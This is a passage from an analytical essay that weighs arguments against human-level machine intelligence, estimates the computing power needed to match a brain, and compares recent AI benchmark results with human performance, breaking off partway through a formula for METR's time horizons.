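There is reason to doubt both estimates. Hagan and colleagues point out that Tegmark's formula implies that superpositions decohere faster as the temperature approaches absolute zero, the opposite of what experimenters observe, and their own corrected formula has the same defect. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 recalculation, gave decoherence times of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, depending on which interaction with the surroundings it modelled.

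Experiments provide some evidence that microtubules have unusual optical properties. In isolated microtubules, energy from absorbed light spreads about 6.6 nanometres between molecules of the amino acid tryptophan. Ma and Wang consider the pattern of this spread hard to explain by classical hopping alone. Two anaesthetics shorten the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one pair of joined tubulin molecules, and Orch OR requires vast numbers of these molecules to act as a single quantum state.

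If consciousness depends on microtubules, a drug that stabilises them might delay anaesthesia. Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this on eight rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They timed how long each rat breathed the anaesthetic isoflurane before it failed to right itself when turned on its back. The researchers doing the timing did not know which injections contained the drug. Seven of the eight rats took longer after receiving the drug, and the average delay across all eight was 69 seconds.

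The order of the sessions weakens this result. Every rat had its drug-free sessions first, and rats can become more tolerant of isoflurane with repeated exposure. Four rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over their series of sessions. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for about 40 seconds, too little to explain the whole difference. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 13 to 43 seconds, which includes the 40 seconds that tolerance could account for.

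Ma and Wang report that a study of mice using other microtubule drugs broadly replicated the effect, so microtubules may well play some part in anaesthesia. That part need not be quantum, because microtubules also transport materials inside neurons and affect how axons fire, and a drug could alter the response to an anaesthetic through either. The neuroscientist Michael Wiest, who worked on the rat experiment, views the evidence for the quantum theory more favourably. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), he also cites signals from living human brains as direct evidence of an entangled quantum state. Another review, *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, concludes that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism. Even *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, which is sympathetic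 to the theory, presents its evidence as a reason to measure quantum coherence in microtubules directly.

Better evidence of quantum effects in the brain would not show that computers cannot match people. Computers can simulate ordinary quantum processes, though perhaps slowly, so the objection also depends on Penrose's proposal that collapse is uncomputable, for which there is no experimental evidence. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* notes that an experiment has refuted a related theory of collapse by the physicist Lajos Diósi, which predicted faint radiation. Penrose's version predicts no radiation, so the experiment does not rule it out. Even if brains did use such a process, engineers could in principle build machines that use it too, as Chalmers pointed out.

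### Complex systems that mathematics cannot model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, and they argue that no such model of a complex system is possible.

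Landgrebe and Smith's argument relies largely on two properties of complex systems. Such systems are non-ergodic, which means averages over time or over many cases lose information about what the system will do. They are also non-Markovian, which means the next step depends on more of the past than the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith's main example is conversation. What people say depends on their intentions at that moment, so no body of past conversations is a fair sample of future ones. They write that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

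The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, doubts that the mathematics is impossible. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he observes that the book repeatedly says no "known" or "existing" type of mathematics can model these systems. To reach their conclusion, the authors would have to prove that no future type could either, and they offer no such proof. The complex-systems specialists they cite take the opposite view and describe such systems as algorithmic.

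Rapaport also asks why the model would have to be exact. Landgrebe and Smith hold that a machine needs exact predictions to replace people at complex tasks in natural environments. But people do those tasks without them. Human drivers cannot foresee everything other drivers will do, and they have accidents. A self-driving car would match them if it had no more serious accidents than they do, even if nobody could prove it safe. This reply seems decisive on whether human-level machine intelligence is possible, since that requires skilled human performance, not a forecast of what a particular person will say next.

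The two technical properties are also not enough to establish the argument's conclusion. A program can store a long history if behaviour depends on it, and where averages mislead, a simulation can follow a single case step by step without averaging. Chaos will eventually make the simulation diverge from the original, but an emulation only has to behave as the original might have done.

Finally, Rapaport rejects the claim that emulating the brain is the only way to make a machine do what people do. Researchers need only reproduce the function, by whatever method works, and they can aim for any point within a range of human-level intelligence. Recent evidence also counts against the claim about language. Chatbots trained on samples of past text now hold long conversations on subjects their designers never anticipated. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that this falls short of mastering language,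 but their argument about training material would lead one to expect far less.

### A proof that learning from people is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Roughly, that means the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem, so even moderately large cases would take too long to solve. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but dispute the premise about resources. They infer that any AI systems made in the near future are "at best decoys".

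The proof concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than random guessing would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in s. The bars stand for the number of behaviours in a set. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If one of four possible behaviours is human-like, guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n, the program then needs to succeed only 26 per cent of the time. The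 engineer's method needs to find such a program only with a probability that is not negligible.

The theorem is that no efficient method can do even this. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be NP-hard. The problem gives a set of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and guarantees that either a short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to determine which is true. An engineer who could solve AI-by-Learning efficiently could apply her method to these questions and test the resulting program. If it did noticeably better than chance, she would know that the first case held. She would therefore have a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, which nearly all computer scientists believe does not exist.

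Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to how the proof uses D. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial distributions. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every distribution that can be sampled efficiently, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

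To show the flaw in the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and leaves every step unchanged. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it since 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable, although that task is trivially easy.

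Real data have structure that a learner can use. A record of human chess moves obeys the rules of chess, and natural images are made up of edges, textures and objects. A learning method also has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks suit images because their bias fits the structure of images. A theorem about the worst possible distribution does not apply to a method whose bias fits the actual data. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij states the theorem more modestly, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

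One way to repair the proof would be to find human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the worst case. People can follow algorithms, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could recover the rule from examples. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small, so people usually write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has a much easier task. Most algorithms that people carry out also exist as computer code, which the training data could include.

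Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human-level intelligence is tractable, and good inductive biases for it might never be found. But children acquire most of their skills from experience, using whatever biases evolution gave them. So some combination of bias and data is enough to produce human-level intelligence, even if evolution took a very long time to find the bias.

### New uses for old things

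In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman base their objection on how living things use objects. They argue that general intelligence depends on finding new affordances, the opportunities or obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. Kauffman has long used the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, and no rule derives one use from another, since the fact that it turns screws doesn't imply that it can spear fish.

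Roli and his co-authors conclude that no algorithm can handle affordances in general, because an algorithm works only with the categories its designers gave it. Organisms can step outside such categories, they argue, because they continually make and repair themselves. An organism has to stay alive, so things matter to it and it has a reason to notice what might help. They therefore hold that the current algorithmic approach to AI cannot produce AGI. Like the argument from Gödel, this one is directed against the premise that a computer could reproduce what matters in a brain.

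The argument's weak step is the inference that no algorithm can find all of an object's uses because nobody can list them. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, yet a short program can generate new ones indefinitely. To find a use, a program needs a way to test objects against a purpose. Suppose a robot has to hold a door open, and its program records only the size, shape and stiffness of the objects in the room, which include a screwdriver. A search for something stiff that fits the gap would find the screwdriver, even though no programmer had listed "doorstop" as one of its uses.

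Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that nobody can list all the relevant properties either. The next task might depend on whether the screwdriver conducts electricity, or what a neighbour would pay to borrow it. This is a better objection, but people have finite senses and brains, so they face the same difficulty. When a person forms a new concept, something in the brain changes, and nothing in the argument shows that a learning program could not imitate that change. Neural networks already form categories in training that no designer specified. A machine can also get goals from its users. Whether it would be as inventive without needs of its own is an open question about motivation and design, which a theorem about lists cannot settle.

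### Understanding and consciousness

John Searle's Chinese Room, presented in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is the best-known argument that a computer could not have a mind. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which make excellent answers. To the people outside, the room seems to contain a fluent speaker, but the man understands none of the Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

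The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still argue over this exchange.

Whoever is right, Searle's thought experiment cannot show that a machine would give worse answers than a person, because it assumes the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle considered people a kind of machine, and thought an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could also think and understand. He argued that manipulating symbols does not supply those powers.

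The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends what he calls biological naturalism, the view that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Brains have no clean division between software and hardware. A neuron's signalling is closely tied to its metabolism, and Seth thinks the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by regulating it. On this view, even a very detailed simulation of a brain might not be conscious. But Seth also distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, and argues that making machines more intelligent need not make them conscious. His view therefore allows for a machine that can do every intellectual task without being conscious.

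Searle's and Seth's arguments would bear on ability only if some task required understanding or experience. Every unconscious machine would then fail a test of that task, however it was built, but neither Searle nor Seth proposes such a test. Conscious experience may help people combine information or deal with novelty. If so, it helps by changing what their neurons do, and the question is whether a machine could reproduce those changes. Consciousness matters a great deal to whether such a machine could be harmed or should have rights.

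### What each objection would rule out

To show that human-level machine intelligence is physically impossible, an argument would have to apply to every non-biological machine, and none of the six clearly does. Seth's comes closest, but it is about consciousness rather than intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain is not a machine of any kind, but their detailed argument is about software and the models it would need. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman link invention to self-maintenance, but their conclusion is about algorithms and might not apply to an artificial system that maintained itself.

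These arguments apply mainly to digital computers. Lucas and Penrose argue that programs cannot do what mathematicians do, Orch OR proposes a physical process that programs could not simulate, and Searle denies that programs can understand. If one of the arguments about ability succeeded, engineers would need a different kind of hardware to build a human-level machine. That would weaken the claim that such a machine would easily exceed human ability, but not the claim that it is physically possible.

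The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues applies only to building a machine by learning from examples of human behaviour, as does Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about training material. Both are relevant to how present AI systems are made, but neither rules out copying the structure of a brain directly, which requires no inference from behaviour.

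## How much computing a human-level machine would need

The argument from physics leaves open how much hardware a human-level machine would need, which could be one desktop computer or more than anyone could build. Researchers usually state the requirement in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (such as additions or multiplications) a computer does on non-integer numbers each second. Estimates run from about what a gaming PC can do to more than 20 orders of magnitude beyond a large data centre, mostly because researchers disagree about which details of a neuron matter.

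### Matching a brain and copying one

To match a brain, a machine only has to do the same tasks equally well. Copying the processes inside the brain as well can take far more computing. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compares two ways to multiply two numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and let the simulated calculator do the multiplication. Both give the same answer, but the simulation has to track thousands of parts and takes orders of magnitude longer.

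Old games consoles show how much more computing a more exact imitation of a machine needs. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play its games, sometimes with a patch for a particular title. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful imitation struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the console's clock speed. Simulating every transistor takes even more computing. In 2011, the fastest computers could not do this in real time even for Pong, a game from 1972.

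Human-level machine intelligence requires only matching. A brain emulation falls somewhere between matching and copying.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He assumed that computers can do such tasks in principle, and that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough.

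It is easier to use the brain to show that an amount of computing is enough for a human-level machine than to show that it is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists. A builder can count the bricks in that bridge to learn how many are enough, but another design might need far fewer.

### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's working parts. A model of a cell only has to receive and send the right signals, as in the thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one. He divides this computing into ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and everything else.

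For the synapses, the calculation is a single multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike at a synapse

Most estimates put the number of synapses between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. For the average firing rate, Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Several older estimates used an average of around a hundred, which some neurons can exceed but which would take more energy than the brain has available. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that even an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and he estimated the average in the cortex at 0.16. Recordings tend to suggest higher rates than that, partly because active cells are easier to find.

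The FLOP per spike is harder to pin down. A computer can represent a spike's effect on the receiving cell's voltage with one addition, and 8-bit numbers are probably precise enough. But the effect also builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and one published estimate allows 40 FLOP for that. Carlsmith uses 100 as his high figure, which leaves room for other complications. The two ends of the range are then:

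Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor cost. But the calculation above charges for a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas a simulation may have to check every neuron at every time step, perhaps a thousand times a second or more. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

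| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple function, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model: two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model: follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer neural network that imitates a detailed model of a cortical neuron | 10⁷ | 1 ms | 10²¹ |

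Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is already more than is needed, so his range for firing is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Simpler models have had some success at predicting spikes. In one test on cells in a dish, a model that adds up its input and fires at a moving threshold predicted about 60 per cent of the spikes in one type of neuron and 82 per cent in another. For retinal cells responding to a film of natural scenes, a simple model's predictions correlated about 80 per cent with the real responses, while the cells' responses to repeated showings correlated only 85 to 90 per cent with one another.

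These results are encouraging, but many of them come from isolated tissue under artificial stimulation. Researchers cannot yet record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, and they do not know what most neurons do, so it is hard to say whether the spikes a model misses are noise or are important to the neuron's function.

Learning requires additional computing, but the amount is uncertain. The most common method of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computing needed to run them, because each forward pass requires a backward pass of about the same size. Three of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured a figure of this size for brains. Many of the physical changes behind memory, such as growing new synapses, are also rare compared with spikes, so they may add little. But no one knows the brain's learning rule, and some rules that engineers use need far more computing.

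The remaining signals include chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, electric fields, and exchanges with the glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Compared with spikes, each is slower, less precise in where it acts, less common or less clearly relevant to ability. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), concludes that some may be important but that they probably don't raise the total much. A signal that changes once a second can take little computing power to simulate even if it matters a great deal to a person.

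### Three other ways to estimate it

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, estimates how much computing that job needs, and scales up to the whole brain. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, which sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that each fibre carries a signal about edges and motion in one patch of the scene ten times a second, and that producing each signal takes 100 calculations. The retina therefore performs the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison is by neurons, mass, synapses or energy use, so the whole brain would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

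The retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells would need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, and scaling up from those figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because the networks may be much larger than necessary, and predicting a cell's exact spikes is harder than doing something equally useful with the image.

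Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier of the time needed about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. If true human performance would take 100 times as much, and the task occupies between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain, matching the whole brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He admits that he largely made up the two assumptions, so the estimate's agreement with his main range is only weak evidence for that range.

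A third approach, the limit method, starts from the brain's power consumption of 20 watts. Erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, so a conventional computer running on that much power could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A machine might need more than this to match a brain, because the brain's operations need not resemble a computer's and might erase far fewer bits. Carlsmith thinks a higher requirement is unlikely, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that the brain uses energy much less efficiently than physics allows.

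The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many times per second signals cross connections in a brain, then multiplied that by the FLOP/s supercomputers have for each crossing they can make per second. The result was 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The computer scientist Paul Christiano made a looser comparison and found that the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of a V100, a processor from the late 2010s that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either calculation, and the difference between them shows how rough the method is.

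Carlsmith judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. These are his personal probabilities. He is not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. His four methods also depend on much of the same incomplete neuroscience, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent measurements would be.

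### What drives the rival estimates

Byrnes gets a lower figure by changing Carlsmith's inputs. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, which seems to come from generous rounding and an unexplained number in a talk. He also thinks that 0.1 spikes per second is closer to the truth than 1, and that one FLOP per spike is enough, because much of what a synapse does may amount to simple logic. He then lowers the estimate by another factor of perhaps 100, on the assumption that programmers understand the brain's methods and write them directly for a silicon chip. Byrnes concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound, and he gives a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AGI as able as John von Neumann at human speed.

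The changes to the synapse count and the firing rate are reasonable interpretations of limited evidence. The factor of 100 is more speculative, and Byrnes says he offers no justification for it. It also applies only after someone has discovered how the brain learns, and his forecast is for three years after knowledge of how to build such a machine has spread. If he is badly wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers miss some principle that makes brains efficient and make up for it with brute force.

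At the high end, a 2015 estimate in Carlsmith's survey is about 10²¹ FLOP/s. It is higher mainly because of how it treats dendrites. In the simplest models, dendrites only carry signals to the cell body, but real dendrites can produce their own spikes and combine their inputs in complicated ways. The estimate therefore treats each neuron as something like a small convolutional network. It attributes most of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, where a single large cell may have 100,000 synapses.

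Modeling active dendrites need not take so much computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP each, and applies a 10-FLOP function to the sum, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendrites instead each add up 100 inputs and apply their own 10-FLOP function, and the cell body then combines the ten results in the same way, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. A tree of dendrites can't have more such functions than it has inputs, so even in the extreme case the total would rise about elevenfold. But this reasoning, which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Dario Amodei, assumes a model that processes every input at every step. In a model that processes inputs only when spikes arrive, computing hundreds of dendritic functions every millisecond could raise the total by a factor of 100 or more.

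The best evidence that dendrites take a lot of computing to simulate is the seven-layer network in the table above. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues found that they needed a network of that size to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, though they expected that a smaller one might also work. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty came from something specific in the dendrites.

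A neuron may do less useful work than the network needed to predict it. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but, as Carlsmith points out, the hurricane cannot do what the supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by training a single living neuron to do a task that a network of this size can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron could do it, estimates near 10²¹ would become much more plausible.

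Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation gives the highest figures, because it covers copying as well as matching. Their estimates, as Carlsmith reports them, depend on the level of detail:

| What the emulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ |
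| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The figure for spiking neurons is above Carlsmith's whole range, even though both describe spikes passing through synapses. This is mainly because the emulation updates every synapse at each time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. Updating 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second takes 10¹⁸ updates per second, but if each synapse receives one spike per second, only one update in a thousand processes a spike. Estimates for emulations in finer detail are higher still because each cell contains an enormous number of molecules.

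In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants tended to think that the level of detail needed lay between spiking neurons and metabolism. People who attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample, but even among them the uncertainty covered seven orders of magnitude of computing power. If an emulation had to follow individual molecules, no foreseeable digital computer could run it, and copying a brain would require some other kind of hardware that did a neuron's job directly.

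### Chips, data centres and a lifetime of learning

Nvidia's B200, an AI processor introduced in 2024, can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. That is several times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, and about a twentieth of the top of his main range. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could do 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Judged by arithmetic alone, it could run 450,000 human-level machines if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 4,500 if each needed 10¹⁷, and less than half of one if each needed 10²¹.

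These are peak rates, and memory or data transfer may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. A machine that stored one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 500 such chips, and would have to move that data to the arithmetic circuits fast enough. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network in the 2000s, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so, according to Carlsmith, his program regenerated them at every time step. A machine that only had to match a brain's abilities might need far less memory, since many synapses may hold duplicate or useless information.

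Running a trained system takes much less computation than training it, so a fair comparison has to include the computation used in learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and the main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the largest published estimates. If 10¹⁵ is right, that is about 500 times the computation a person's brain does in thirty years.

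One explanation is that present training methods are wasteful compared with the brain's. Another is that a person starts with a great deal that evolution developed over millions of generations, and the thirty-year figure leaves out the computation this took. Brains may also compute much more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, thirty years would come to 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

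Byrnes notes that raising an engineer to age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. The writer Holden Karnofsky has suggested that the same ratio for AI systems may be several hundred million. Some people explain the difference by saying that a brain with so many synapses would ideally learn for millions of years, which no animal lives long enough to do. Byrnes finds that only partly convincing and suspects that the brain learns by a different method. If so, someone who discovered that method could train a human-level machine with far less hardware than developers use now.

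### Wiring diagrams and simulated brains

Brain emulation has progressed more slowly than computer chips. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020, according to Carlsmith, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. One researcher on the OpenWorm project told him that existing models did not capture even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle than lack of computing power. Researchers need to know how strong each connection is and how each cell responds to its inputs, but the map shows only which neurons connect.

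In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of the connections in an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to model the brain with very simple neurons, which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. When they stimulated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted many of the cells involved in starting to feed. This supports the view that simple neurons can be enough, at least for short chains of reflex-like behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about learning, because the model did not learn.

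In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and more than half a billion synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the cells' activity with their connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger than this sample.

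Simulations can be much bigger than maps if their builders use averages to fill in the missing connections. Late in 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications reported a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran much slower than a living mouse's cortex, even on Fugaku, a supercomputer that can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons at the speed of a living brain, with the same detail and efficiency, would take more than 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is above the level that Carlsmith thought unlikely to be necessary. The simulated cortex did not learn or control a body, so its size is weak evidence of how close anyone is to reproducing what a mouse can do.

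Researchers would need more than additional data to work out which details to keep. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in 2017 on a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a simple chip that engineers understand completely. They could observe and alter every part of it, but Carlsmith reports that when they applied the standard methods of neuroscience, they found interesting patterns but couldn't usefully explain how the chip processes information. Researchers who don't know which details matter in an emulation have to include more of them to be safe, and each further level of detail in the roadmap can multiply the computing required by a hundred or much more.

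## How close present AI systems come to skilled people

In late 2026, the best AI systems outperformed nearly everyone on many problems with checkable answers, but they still did worse than skilled people at work that requires deciding what is worth doing and when it is good enough. This shortfall does not show that human-level machine intelligence is physically impossible, since the systems' designers might have used the wrong method or made them too small. A machine that matched skilled people across intellectual work would prove that it is possible, because anything that exists is physically possible.

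### Mathematics problems and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Epoch found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, scored 98 per cent on the corrected tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

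The benchmark compares a model's answers with known answers, and no sample of mathematicians has taken it under the same conditions. Each problem is solvable by at least one specialist, but mathematicians usually work in one or two fields, so probably no individual could solve nearly all of them. Astra therefore seems to have a broader range than any one mathematician. Its score is weaker evidence of how it compares with a specialist in the specialist's own field, where much of the work is choosing which problem to attempt.

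Genewein and colleagues list AI results that go beyond benchmarks, such as a proof about a version of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The mathematical results count against Penrose's view that mathematical understanding needs a process no computer can simulate. He could still hold that some mathematics requires such a process, but a great deal of research mathematics evidently does not.

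ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new, using turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This baseline is harder to beat than one that included people who gave up, but it still represents ordinary people rather than experts.

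A model's score on these games depends heavily on its harness, the software that presents the task to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it decides to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had found in July that similar settings tripled the score of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

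The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with it, so the fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Two models from earlier in 2026 scored under 0.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to whether any machine can match people at these games, because a person also keeps a train of thought from one move to the next, and a model together with its harness is still a machine.

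With the Provider Adapter and its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient because it thought a machine would need much more trial and error to learn the rules. But the games are closed puzzles in which the same action always gets the same response, so they are much easier to learn by experiment than most of what people learn at work.

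### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, compares them with people by the length of the tasks the models can complete. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is how long they take a person, not how long the model runs. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

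Both horizons come from one fitted curve, which has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

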